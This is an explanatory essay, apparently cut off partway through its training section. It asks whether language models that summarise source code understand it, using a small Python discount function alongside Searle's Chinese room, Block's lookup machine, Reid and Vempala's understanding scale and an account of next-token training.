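# Whether language models that summarise source code understand it

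## The claim and the two ways of reading it

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can describe computer programs. A user can paste in 3,000 lines of Python, ask what the program does, and get back a few fluent and often accurate paragraphs. Some people who work with these models take such a description as evidence that the model has worked out how the parts of the program fit together. Others think that the model recognises the kind of program and writes the kind of description that usually goes with it.

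### Code, names and behaviour

Source code is the text that a programmer writes and a computer carries out. Here is a small piece of it in Python, constructed as an example to come back to:

```python
def apply_discount(prices, limit):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        if price > limit:
            price = price * 0.9
        total = total + price
    return total
```

The function goes through a list of prices, takes 10% off any price above the limit, and adds each result to a running total, which it returns at the end. Given the prices 50, 120 and 80 and a limit of 100, it cuts the 120 to 108, leaves the other two unchanged and returns 238.

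Indentation is part of Python's syntax, its strict rules of form. If the sixth line were indented four more spaces, it would fall under the `if`, and the function would add up only the expensive items and return 108. The names `apply_discount`, `prices`, `limit`, `total` and `price` are identifiers, which the programmer chooses. Replacing them consistently with `f`, `a`, `b`, `c` and `d` would still give 238. Comments, the notes that programmers leave for one another after a `#`, don't affect the result either. This function has none, but a comment reading "10% off expensive items" would give a reader half of the explanation.

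A program's behaviour is the outputs and effects it produces for each input. Its purpose is what it is for, and why its author wrote it this way. A shop might use `apply_discount` to clear expensive stock or to honour a deal with one customer, and the seven lines would be the same in both cases. They also don't explain why an item priced exactly at the limit gets no discount. *Why LLMs can't make your code simpler* (2026), an essay published by Answer.AI, gives a realistic example. Whether a team should adopt a ready-made library for connecting to many AI providers depends on whether it wants to try many providers or would rather keep control of its own code, and that information "does not live in the code".

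A code summary is a description in ordinary language of what a piece of code does, and sometimes of what it is for. A good one for the example would be: "Adds up a list of prices, taking 10% off each price above a given limit, and returns the total." How much of this could someone write without reading the function? The name `apply_discount` gives away that there is a discount. The names of the two inputs add that it falls on prices and that some limit plays a part. The figure of 10% is in none of them, and even a reader who knew that figure could not tell from the first line which of several functions was meant:

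| A function that fits the first line | Result for 50, 120, 80 and limit 100 |
|---|---|
| 10% off each price above the limit, then the total (the actual code) | 238 |
| 10% off the whole bill once the bill passes the limit | 225 |
| 10% off only the part of each price that lies above the limit | 248 |
| 10% off each price above the limit, returned as a list | 50, 108, 80 |

"Applies a discount to a list of prices, subject to a limit" is true of all four. It reads well, and writing it requires reading only the first line. Much of the dispute is about how many sentences in an impressive summary are like this.

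### The model and the 3,000 lines

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It writes by predicting one token after another. The goal, according to a University of Illinois course text, is to "fill in the missing value in a provided pattern". After learning to do this, most models get further training to follow instructions, such as a request for a summary.

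The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take into account at once. Google's *Long context*, a guide for developers, compares it to short-term memory and equates a million tokens with 50,000 lines of code at 80 characters a line. At that rate of 20 tokens a line, a 3,000-line program takes 60,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* (2025) equates a million tokens with more than 75,000 lines, which would put the same program at 40,000 tokens or fewer. Real Python has many short and blank lines, so 30,000 to 60,000 tokens is a fair estimate, though it rests on vendors' round figures rather than a count. Earlier models, with windows of 8,000 tokens, could have held about 400 lines. A million-token window holds the whole program and leaves more than nine tenths of the space free, so the model has the full text available while it writes,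 although models do not always make good use of everything in a long window.

In 2022, users pasted snippets of code into these systems by hand. A coding system of late 2026 is a language model inside a program that acts on its requests. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) explains in *Imitation Intelligence, my keynote for PyCon US 2024* that the model writes out a request to use a tool, and the surrounding program carries it out and feeds back the result, repeatedly. With tools for opening files and running commands, such a system can edit a program, test it and try again. In a conversation that Willison published in mid-2026, Anthropic staff recalled that when the company's Opus 4 model appeared, users were still reading permission prompts as the system worked. They said that with the newer Fable, many features come out right from a single request, though this is a vendor's account of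 its own product. A system that can run `apply_discount` can report 238 without having understood anything. The question of understanding is about what a model can get from the text of a program, so a test has to separate that from what the system gets by running the program.

### The argument from the summary

The 3,000-line program is an illustration rather than a recorded experiment, but similar cases are easy to find. Machel Reid, a Google DeepMind researcher, recalls in Google's *What is a long context window?* that his team gave the model Gemini 1.5 Pro an entire code base and it wrote the documentation. In a 2025 thread on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one commenter wrote that the later Gemini 2.5 Pro could take in hundreds of thousands of lines with "a surprisingly good chance of figuring things out". Another replied that language models don't really understand what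 code does when it runs, though neither commenter had measured anything.

Set out in steps, the case for understanding goes like this:

1. The summary is accurate, and it is specific to this program. It contains statements that would be false of most programs of the same kind.
2. Neither the program nor a description of it was in the model's training data, so the model did not copy the summary.
3. Some of the statements concern facts that appear on no single line. A setting near the top, say, decides which records the program deletes 2,000 lines later.
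4. The most plausible way to get facts like that right, again and again, is to work out how the parts of the program depend on one another.
5. So the model has worked this out, at least in part.

The conclusion attributes structural comprehension to the model, meaning a grasp of how the parts of a program depend on one another and so produce its behaviour. The argument is an inference to the best explanation, not a proof. Teachers often make the same inference about students, and they have grounds for it. According to *Comparing Code Explanations Created by Students and Large Language Models*, students who can describe in general terms how code will behave over all possible inputs also tend strongly to be good at writing code. A good summary from a student is therefore decent evidence of wider skill. It is much less clear whether the inference carries over to a model, because the correlation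 comes from people, none of whom has read millions of programs with explanations.

### The rival reading

On the other reading, the model completes patterns. It produces a likely description based on the code's resemblance to earlier text, without working out what the code does. Someone who holds this view can accept that the summary is accurate and that the program was new, but disputes the fourth step. Most long programs consist largely of parts that thousands of other programs share, such as loading settings, querying a database or logging errors. Programmers also choose identifiers to show what each part does, and repeat this information in comments. A model could therefore produce a good summary of a program nobody had seen before by recognising the parts, using the names and comments, and combining the usual descriptions.

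An early example shows how hard it can be to tell the difference. In *Using GPT-3 to explain how code works*, Willison (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a short Python program that splits text into labelled pieces. The program uses a regular expression, a compact notation for patterns in text, with seven alternatives, five of which are named in the code: `string`, `float`, `int`, `id` and `punct`. GPT-3 explained each of these correctly, saying for example that "float" matches anything that looks like a floating-point number. Willison found the explanation "really good, really clear", but GPT-3 could have derived those five descriptions from the names. It also identified the two unnamed patterns, which match comments and white space. This counts in its favour, though less so because both patterns are very common in other programs.

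The explanation also omits that, because those two patterns have no names, the program discards whatever they match. GPT-3's overview lists comments among the types of token and describes the program as outputting every match. When Willison asked specifically about the expression that does the discarding, GPT-3 explained that it labels the tokens but not that it discards some matches. Later in the same post, GPT-3 confidently answered a question about which of two database queries was more efficient. Willison thought the answer very misleading and called the model "a huge pattern generator". GPT-3 is long out of date, and its mistakes don't indicate the error rate of a 2026 model, but it is still hard to tell from a pleasing explanation whether a model understands the code.

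Some who favour this reading say that models interpolate, meaning that they fill in between examples they have already seen. In a remark that Willison (2024) reposted, the AI researcher François Chollet described language models as a curve fitted to a very large dataset, working "via memorization and interpolation". The programmer who blogs as antirez also thinks that models can at most interpolate, but adds that one able to do so freely across all the code it had seen would replace 99% of programmers. The worry is more about reliability. The security company Trail of Bits points out in *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) that probable output is fine for brainstorming but less so where the meaning of code must be preserved.

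However, the rival reading, that models only complete patterns, tends to become impossible to refute, which counts against it. Hacker News' *The Timmy Trap* (2025) is a thread about an essay whose author holds that language models only shorten texts, since a true summary needs context from outside the text. One commenter objected that a model had written a surprisingly good summary of a friend's unpublished film script. Someone replied that every element of the story had very likely occurred many times in the training data. That may be true, but almost any text has familiar elements if it is divided finely enough. If that is always a sufficient explanation, no summary could count as evidence against pattern completion.

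Sceptics may be making a modest claim or a stronger one. The modest claim is that a summary is weak evidence of understanding, because pattern completion might have produced it too, and this seems right. The stronger claim is that models can only complete patterns because their makers trained them to predict text, which does not follow. *Against LLM Reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that training on prediction shapes what a model writes without revealing how the model works inside. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* criticises the best-known sceptical slogan, "stochastic parrot", and separates it into several claims: some that were true of earlier systems but no longer hold, some that depend on a philosophical position, and some that no evidence could refute. It is plainly hostile to the slogan, but it leaves open one question that tests can address, which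 is how well the models' abilities hold up on unfamiliar material.

### Where the readings part

Both readings predict a good summary of a conventional program with helpful names. Their predictions differ when someone alters the program or asks the model for more than a summary.

Suppose a researcher renames `apply_discount` to `count_items` and changes nothing else, so the function still returns the discounted total, 238. A model that follows the code should still describe a discounted total, while one that relies on names should be more likely to describe counting. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) uses this principle in a test called Face/Off, which changes the names and keeps the structure fixed. The paper also notes that descriptive names can help human programmers find faults faster, so it would be unreasonable to expect people or models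 to ignore them. A model may therefore understand the code even if its summary gets somewhat vaguer after renaming, but a confident description of a function that counts items is much harder to reconcile with understanding.

The researcher can also keep the names and change what the code does. If `<` replaces `>`, the function takes 10% off the cheap items and returns 237, though every name still fits. A model that works from structure should change its summary to match, while one that completes patterns may well describe the usual discount on expensive items. Willison's keynote gives an example of this kind of failure from outside programming. In a well-known riddle, a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy because "he's my son", and the answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Riley Goodside rewrote it so that the surgeon was "emphatically male" and the boy's father, which leaves nothing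 to solve. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, still answered that the surgeon was the mother. This is one example from 2024, and Willison made rather a lot of it, but describing the usual program instead of the altered one would be the same mistake.

Questions about particular inputs test understanding further than any summary does. For the prices 200, 100 and 40 and a limit of 100, the function returns 320. It would return 310 if a price equal to the limit also earned the discount, and you can't tell which is correct from the names in the code. The two readings also differ on what should make these questions hard. A model that completes patterns should become less accurate as code becomes less like anything in its training data, whereas the accuracy of a model that works through the code should depend on how much there is to work through, however odd the program looks. Unusual code is often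 also difficult, so a fair test has to vary one while holding the other fixed.

A model might also do both. It could trace seven lines of code step by step but guess what 3,000 lines do, or trace the code only when the names don't suggest what it does.

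## Deciding what would count as understanding

A model that traced short functions and guessed at long programs would understand code in one sense but not in another. People who disagree about whether the model understood the code in the 3,000-line summary often have different senses in mind, so they can disagree even when they agree on everything the model did. Most of these senses fall under four standards.

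Under the ability standard, understanding a program means being able to answer new questions about it, including what would follow from a change. The internal-model standard also requires this ability to rest on internal states that track the program's structure and values. Under the purpose standard, understanding a program means knowing how it relates to the real-world activities it supports and why its author built it as it is. Under the intrinsic standard, understanding means having a mind to which the symbols mean something, however well the system performs.

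A person can meet one of these standards without meeting another, even for a function as small as `apply_discount`. A programmer who joined the shop last week could say what the function returns for any input without knowing that it exists because of a promise to one customer. The manager who made the promise knows why the function exists but may be unable to read Python.

### Grasping what depends on what

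Philosophers who separate understanding from knowledge give the ability standard much of its support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) explains that you can know it is raining just by opening your eyes, without knowing why it is raining or when it will stop. Understanding involves connections, so to understand why a coffee cup spilled, you link the spill to your knee knocking the table. Several philosophers, including Jaegwon Kim, Stephen Grimm and John Greco, think that a person in such cases grasps a relation of dependence, such as causation. Robert Nozick's version is the most useful for testing. He wrote that understanding places a thing "in a network of possibility", so that one sees how it would connect with things that did not happen.

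The encyclopedia's entry is mainly about understanding nature and other people, and has little on texts. The idea carries over to programs easily enough, because the dependencies in a program are exact and anyone can check them by running the code. Someone might know that `apply_discount` returns 238 for the prices 50, 120 and 80 and a limit of 100 because a colleague said so. Someone who understands the function can also say what would happen if the line that adds to the total came before the `if`. The function would still cut 120 to 108, but only after adding the full price, so it would return 250. If `total = 0` moved to the start of the loop's body, the total would reset to zero at every price, and the function would return 80, the last price.

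One reason to insist on answers to questions like these is that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone understands. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel warned that an explanation can resolve someone's perplexity and still be no good, and Henk de Regt later argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. They were writing about science, but the same applies to code summaries. A reader's satisfaction with a fluent summary is weak evidence that the reader understands the program, and weaker evidence that the model does.

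### A scale for understanding algorithms

Reid and Vempala (2024) give a detailed version of the ability standard for computing in *Does GPT Really Get It?* They define understanding by what it allows someone to do, because they want a definition they can test. They adopt the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's view that to understand a thing is to be able to modify one's internal representation of it so as to draw useful inferences. This differs from the internal-model standard, despite sounding like it, because Wilkenfeld declined to say how such a representation must be organised, and Reid and Vempala score only the answers.

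Their scale has five levels, and their main example is Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers. The GCD is the largest number that divides both. The algorithm divides the larger number by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, and so on until the remainder is 0. For 24 and 15 the remainders are 9, 6, 3 and 0, so the GCD is 3. The last column of this table adds matching questions about `apply_discount`, using the same three prices and limit where a question needs them.

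| Level | What the person or model can do | Example for Euclid's algorithm | Example for `apply_discount` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get simple cases right | Find the GCD of 24 and 15 | What does it return? (238) |
| 2 | Show the steps | Find the GCD of 462 and 948, showing each step | What is `total` after each price? (50, 158, 238) |
| 3 | Give complete instructions | Write a function that finds the GCD | Write the function in another programming language |
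| 4 | Find an input with a given property, or explain the algorithm to a particular audience | Which number below 55 takes the most steps when paired with 55? (34) | Which prices above the limit add less to the total than a price of exactly 100? (those below about 111.11) |
| 5 | Say what a change to the algorithm or the input would do | Does doubling the larger number always add divisions? (No: 3 and 2 take two, 6 and 2 take one) | What if the addition came before the `if`? (250) |

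Reid and Vempala point out that a hard-coded script could reach the first three levels, which concern recalling a procedure and carrying it out. Judging whether a model understands therefore depends mainly on the last two. The question about prices just above the limit shows why. Under this function, an item marked 105 costs the customer 94.50, less than an item marked 100. No line of the code states this, and a person who had only memorised a description of the function would have no reason to notice it.

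Reid and Vempala tested the scale by giving students on algorithms courses five questions, one for each level. Some students were asked about Euclid's algorithm and others about the Ford-Fulkerson algorithm, which finds how much can flow through a network of pipes or roads of limited capacity by repeatedly choosing a route with spare capacity and filling it. Reid and Vempala excluded students who said they did not understand the algorithm or left most of the survey blank, which left 23 of the 34. Scores fell steadily from the first question to the fifth. The ten doctoral students did better than the undergraduates on the last two questions but not detectably better on the first three, as one would expect if the scale measures depth.

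Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then took randomised versions of the same survey. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored about the same and beat GPT-3.5 on every question. GPT-4's scores were close to those of the doctoral students, but the students still did better on questions about changes. Unlike the students, the models did better at writing code than at working through examples. Reid and Vempala suggest this may be because the training data contains plenty of code for such common algorithms.

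One of the models' failures is more informative than the averages. The researchers asked for a network on which Ford-Fulkerson would fill exactly six routes before stopping. The easy answer is six separate routes side by side. Of the nine students who got the question, six drew that and three left it blank. None of the models' networks worked. The students presumably took a shortcut, using what they knew about what makes the algorithm stop instead of running it in their heads.

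The scores are out of date, since all three models are several generations behind those of late 2026. The student sample was also small, and Reid and Vempala say that tiredness may have lowered the students' scores, so they do not conclude that the newer models understood the algorithms better than undergraduates did. Testing a newer model would not remove the other difficulty, which is that both algorithms are in many textbooks. A model may have read many times that consecutive Fibonacci numbers, such as 34 and 55, are the slowest case for Euclid's algorithm. Reid and Vempala reply that random numbers made the exact questions new, and that students have also met these facts before. This is a good reply for the calculations but a much weaker one for the explanations. The survey also asked about famous algorithms by name, whereas someone summarising an unfamiliar program has to work out its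 structure from the code. The scale is still useful for that task, though the results are little evidence of how well models do it.

### What there is to understand in a program

A program of 3,000 lines contains far more to understand than Euclid's algorithm does, and people who teach programming have a way of sorting it. Carsten Schulte, a professor of computing education, proposed the Block Model in 2008 as a tool for teachers. It is a grid, which Kansas State University's *The Block Model* sets out in full. The rows run from atoms (single elements or statements) through blocks (groups of lines that form a unit) and the relations between blocks to the program as a whole. The columns separate the text on the page from what happens when the program runs and from the goals it serves. Here is the grid for `apply_discount`:

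| | The text | What happens when it runs | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms | `price > limit` compares two values | True for 120, false for 50 and 80, when the limit is 100 | Picks out the expensive items |
| Blocks | The `if` and the line indented under it | Turns 120 into 108 and leaves 50 and 80 alone | Gives the discount |
| Relations | `price` appears under the `if` and again in the addition | The reduction comes first, so the reduced price enters the total | Discounting each item is a step towards what the customer owes |
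| Whole | One function with one loop | 50, 120 and 80 give 238 | Clears expensive stock, or keeps a promise to one customer |

Structural comprehension belongs mostly in the middle column, especially in its lower half. The entries on the right are the easiest to guess from the names, except for the last, which nobody could determine from the code. A summary tends to consist of entries from the right-hand column, so a model could fill that column convincingly while leaving the middle one nearly empty. Izu, Schulte and colleagues (2019) use the grid to show teachers which aspects of comprehension an exercise trains, and it can also show which aspects a test of a model covers. Asking a model to explain code tests different parts of the grid than asking it for a returned value.

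Long before the Block Model, Pennington (1986), in *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs*, distinguished four kinds of relation that a reader must find in a program: the goals and their subgoals; the data flow, or how each value changes as the program runs; the control flow, or the order in which statements run; and the conditions that trigger each action. Presenting a program in a way that makes one of these plain tends to hide the others. Pennington illustrated them with fifteen statements of COBOL, an old business language, that process a month's orders. The program calculates the average order for all clients and the average for those who ordered something, but prints only the second figure.

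Finding such relations can also reveal errors, as that small program shows. One statement counts the clients who ordered nothing. Another subtracts that count from the number of clients, and a third divides the month's orders by the result. In a month without orders, the program would try to divide by zero. Each statement looks correct on its own, and a good description of the program's goals would not mention the problem.

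In Pennington's first study, eighty professional programmers answered questions about short programs and tried to recognise lines from them. The results suggested that experts organise their memory of a program by order of execution more than by goals. In the second, forty professionals studied and then modified longer programs. They also seemed to begin with procedure, though their task could affect which relations dominated later. Pennington's work is the usual source for the distinction between a program model, which covers what the code does and in what order, and a situation model, which covers the part of the world the code is about. For `apply_discount`, the program model includes a running total and a test that some prices pass, while the situation model includes a shop with stock to sell and customers who may feel cheated.

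The purpose standard starts from the situation model. Peter Naur, a computer scientist, held that a programmer's real understanding is a theory of how the program relates to the real-world activities it serves, and many people who maintain software would agree. Pennington cites an estimate that professional programmers spend more than half their time modifying and updating existing programs, usually ones that somebody else wrote. A maintainer who knows what every line does but not what the business needs can easily make a change that runs without errors but doesn't meet those needs.

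Research on programmers also complicates the contrast between understanding and pattern completion, because experts rely heavily on patterns. The Raspberry Pi Foundation (2023), a computing-education charity, describes how experts interpret new programs using "plans", familiar chunks of code that do a particular job, while novices may only manage to decode individual words. Fix, Wiedenbeck and Scholtz (1993) list the recognition of recurring patterns among five features of a good mental representation of a program, along with links between the parts, an explicit mapping from code to goals, and grounding in the program's text. An expert who recognises a discount calculation still checks which way the comparison goes. Recognising patterns therefore shouldn't count against a model unless it does nothing more.

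### Searle's Chinese room

The best-known defence of the intrinsic standard is by the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he responded to work by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale, whose programs answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although that isn't in the story. Some researchers concluded that the programs literally understood the stories.

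Searle imagines that he is locked in a room. He knows no Chinese and cannot even tell Chinese writing from meaningless squiggles. People outside hand him three batches of Chinese symbols. The second comes with rules, in English, for matching its symbols to those in the first by shape alone, and the third comes with further rules for handing certain symbols back. He does not know that the people outside call the first batch a script (general information, such as what people know about restaurants), the second a story, the third questions, the symbols he hands back answers, and the rules the program. The rules are so good, and he becomes so quick at following them, that his answers are as good as a native speaker's.

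The outsiders also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. His answers in the two languages look equally good from outside, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. When he handles the Chinese, he has everything that running the program gives a computer. So Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding. The program deals in syntax, the shapes of symbols and the rules for combining them, and syntax alone can't provide semantics, which is what the symbols mean.

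Searle found that researchers who rejected the argument disagreed about what was wrong with it. According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rulebook and the paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes this as a complaint that the example directs attention to the wrong agent. Searle answers by letting the man memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The whole system is now inside him, and he still understands no Chinese. A defender can say that the man now contains a second system that understands Chinese although he does not. Searle objects that this begs the question, since the only reason to believe in such a system is that the answers are good. He has a point, but his opponents can make the same charge against him, because he assumes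 what they deny, that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does.

Others proposed putting the computer inside a robot, with a camera to see and limbs to act, so that its symbols would be connected to the things they refer to. Searle observes that this argument, known as the robot reply, concedes that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the arms, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. His answer could also apply to a coding system that runs a program and reads the result, because the result arrives as more tokens.

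Searle accepts that machines can think, because he counts brains as machines that do. He argues that brains think through their biological causal powers, and that no program has such powers just by being the right program. He considers a program that simulates every firing of the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain, and replies that a man could carry out the same steps by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, without either the man or the pipes understanding Chinese.

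If this argument is sound, no test of a language model's performance bears on whether it understands in Searle's sense. Neither a flawless account of 3,000 lines nor inner states that matched the program's variables would be evidence of such understanding, because the man in the room could go through the same formal steps. The argument doesn't help a sceptic who points to a model's mistakes either, since it would apply equally to a model that made none. Searle says that a programmed computer understands what his car and his adding machine understand, "namely, exactly nothing". People still rely on adding machines, and Searle did not set out to answer whether they should rely on a model's summary. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller have since made a related argument that does concern training, about what a system can learn from text alone.

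### Block's table of answers

Another thought experiment supports the internal-model standard and gives tests a larger role. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine meant to refute the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. The philosopher Michael Dummett, for example, had written that a robot that behaved in the ways essential to a speaker would deserve as much credit for knowing the language as a human speaker does, however different its inner mechanism.

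Block imagines a very large team of programmers who list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which at least one party always replies sensibly. They record the list on tape for a machine to search. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. When the questioner replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one and types the fourth. It can keep this up for the full hour on any subject. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other, and so plays brilliantly without thinking of any of the moves himself.

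A machine of this kind for code would store a list of programs and questions with their answers. Given `apply_discount` and the three prices, it would find the entry and print 238 without adding or comparing any prices. If the ability standard defined understanding, this machine would understand the function. Almost nobody would want to say that, so the example is a good reason to care how a system produces its answers.

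Block doesn't require a system's inner workings to resemble ours. He says it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent just because they processed information quite differently from humans. His argument, if right, shows only that some ways of producing good answers don't count. The internal-model standard goes further by requiring states that stand for the program's parts and values and that the model uses to get its answers. Block also leaves open that programmers might one day build an intelligent machine by giving it general means of learning and solving problems, whereas Searle thinks no program could be enough.

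Ben-Yami (2005) disputes even the limited conclusion, arguing in *Behaviorism and Psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. If that is right, someone who holds the ability standard needs only to examine the machine's behaviour more closely.

### Whether a table could cover unseen programs

Block knew that nobody could build his machine. His paper includes the objection that an hour's conversation might take 100 sentences, and that with 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences to choose from at each point, the machine would have to record 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He replied that the machine need only be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) worked out how long such a machine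 could keep up a conversation, given the physical limits on storing and sending information. His blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) gives a limit of a few seconds.

Block and Shieber can both be right. A machine could in principle give good answers without understanding, by looking them all up, but good answers to enough unpredictable questions are strong evidence that it isn't doing that.

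A lookup table would be just as impractical for code. If `apply_discount` takes three prices and a limit, each a whole number from 1 to 1,000, a table of its results would need a trillion rows, and a fourth price would multiply that by a thousand. The function itself is seven lines long. Even if only one line in ten of a 3,000-line program involves a real choice, and each choice has just two options, there are 2<sup>300</sup> different programs, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. The observable universe is usually estimated to contain 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. No model has a stored answer for each program, so when one correctly answers a detailed question about a program that is really new, it must have used some more general method.

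But this doesn't rule out pattern completion. Block himself suggested a hybrid machine, with a modest store of conversations and a set of tricks. He had in mind a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist in two hundred lines of code, mainly by spotting keywords such as "father" and returning a stock reply. A language model that summarised code by combining the usual descriptions of its familiar parts would be a far richer machine of the same general kind.

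Summaries are especially open to this because a single description can fit many programs, as one did all four discount functions. A store of descriptions that is tiny compared with the number of possible programs could supply passable summaries for most of the conventional ones. It would help much less with questions about which setting decides what a program deletes, or what would happen if the deletion ran before the backup. A correct answer therefore proves more when it would suit fewer other programs. It also proves more when the question is new, because a table of answers to a published test would be quite small, and a model that had seen the test in training could have something close to one.

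### Which tests bear on which standard

Researchers test models on code in several ways, and each kind of test suits some standards better than others. In the table, "direct" means the test measures what the standard requires, and "indirect" means a good result makes it more likely that the model meets the standard. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. The last column assumes that Searle is right.

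| Kind of test | Ability | Internal model | Purpose | Intrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a long summary against the code | Weak, unless the claims are specific to the program | Very weak | Partial, if someone who knows the program's history can check it | None |
| Taking away the names and comments | Direct | Indirect | None | None |
| Changing what the program does but keeping the names | Direct | Indirect | None | None |
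| Asking what new code returns | Direct | Indirect | None | None |
| Looking for the program's values in the model's activations | None without matching answers | Direct, if the model also uses what the researchers find | None | None |
| Asking why the program is as it is | Weak | None | Direct | None |
| Having the model change the program | Direct | Indirect | Partial, if a good change depends on what the program is for | None |

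## What training supplies and what it leaves out

How well a language model can meet any of these standards depends partly on what it learns from in training. Developers usually train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a vast collection. In instruction tuning, it then learns from examples of requests with good responses. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Some developers now also train models on records of what happens inside programs as they run.

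The companies behind the leading commercial models publish little about their recipes. Meta gave a detailed account of one in *CWM* (2025), its report on a research model called Code World Model. The model has 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It is a year old and modest by the standards of late 2026, but it went through all of these stages:

| Stage | Amount of text | Main material |
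|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8 trillion tokens | Mostly English text, about 30% of it code |
| Mid-training | 5 trillion tokens | 30% records of running programs and of software being repaired, 40% other code, 30% earlier material |
| Instruction tuning | 100 billion tokens | Requests with good responses, worked reasoning, some earlier material |
| Reinforcement learning | Depends on the length of the model's attempts | Coding contests, software repairs and mathematics, all scored automatically |

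### The next-token loss

At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures how little probability it gave to the token that actually came. For a text of *T* tokens, the loss is

*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*(*x*<sub>t</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>t−1</sub>), summed over *t* = 1 to *T*,

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to token *x*<sub>t</sub> after reading the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token to which the model gave a probability of 1 costs nothing, and one to which it gave 0.8 costs −ln 0.8, or about 0.22 nats.

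This table uses the line `total = total + price` from `apply_discount`. Its probabilities are invented, but plausible for a decent model that has read the function up to that point.

| Token | Probability | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
| `total` | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| `=` | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| `total` | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| `+` | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| `price` | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The total loss for the line is 0.94 nats, or 0.19 per token. Training then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss on the same text. The model computes a raw score for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If a token has probability *p*, the slope of the loss with respect to its score is *p* − 1 for the right token and *p* for a wrong one. At the last position, the adjustment therefore pushes the score of `price` up with a strength of 0.2. If `limit` had a probability of 0.1, its score would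 go down with half that strength. Pretraining repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

The formula has no term for what the code does when it runs. A model can get a low loss on this line just by recognising a running total, which programmers everywhere write in much the same way. *On the Naturalness of Software* (Abram Hindle and colleagues, 2012) used simple statistical models that predict each token from the few before it, and found Java code considerably more predictable than English. Java's strict grammar explained only part of this, because a model fitted to one project predicted that project better than others. Programmers repeat themselves and one another, and a model that only counts short sequences can exploit this repetition without being able to run anything. A low loss on ordinary code is therefore poor evidence of structural comprehension.

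### What the files hold besides code

Collections of code contain a good deal of other text. Here is what might surround `apply_discount` in a public project, with examples made up for the purpose:

| Material | Example | What a model could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | `# 10% off expensive items` | How people describe such lines |
| Docstring (a description at the top of a function) | "Return the total after discounts." | What a short summary looks like |
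| Test with an expected result | `assert apply_discount([50, 120, 80], 100) == 238` | How the output depends on the code and the input |
| Commit message (a programmer's note on a change) | "Discount each item, not the whole bill. Customers complained." | What a change does, and sometimes why |
| Forum question and answer | "Why do I only get the last price?" "You reset the total inside the loop." | What a particular fault causes |

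Comments and docstrings give a model many pairs of code and description to learn from, so summarising code is close to what the model was trained to do. A good summary is therefore less surprising on either reading. The forum answer differs because it describes what a change to a program would cause, as the highest level of Reid and Vempala's scale requires. However, a model can learn some of these answers as facts about common mistakes without working them out.

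Tests are more demanding, because they include the results that code should return. Suppose that one such result, `238`, is a single token. A model that has learned only that some number of up to three digits tends to follow might give `238` a probability of one in a thousand, for a loss of 6.9 nats. If the model worked out the result and gave it a probability of 0.8, the loss would be 0.22 nats, a reduction of almost 6.7 on one token. Working out what code returns therefore lowers the loss. But if only one token in ten thousand were a result like this, the average reduction would be less than 0.001 nats per token, whereas better guesses about names and layout lower the loss on almost every line. Many expected results are also easy to guess, because they are `True`, `0` or an empty list.

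*CodeAlchemy* (2026), which describes a method for producing training data, also says that next-token prediction gives only a "sparse signal" about what programs mean. From a line such as `x = foo(y)`, a model learns what such lines look like but not which values `x` can take. *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026), a survey of alternative designs for code models, accepts that predicting text can approximate some modelling of a text-based world, but notes that this objective doesn't explicitly include information about how code executes.

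### Instructions and rewards

Instruction tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, though usually only on the response. *Thinking Machines* (Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen, 2026), a review of mathematical reasoning in language models, describes it as training on pairs of inputs and desired outputs. If the input is a function with a request for a summary, and the output is a good summary, training makes similar text more probable. Much of the polish of a model's summaries probably comes from this stage. A true summary and a plausible but false one differ in only a few tokens, so the model mostly practises the form of an explanation here.

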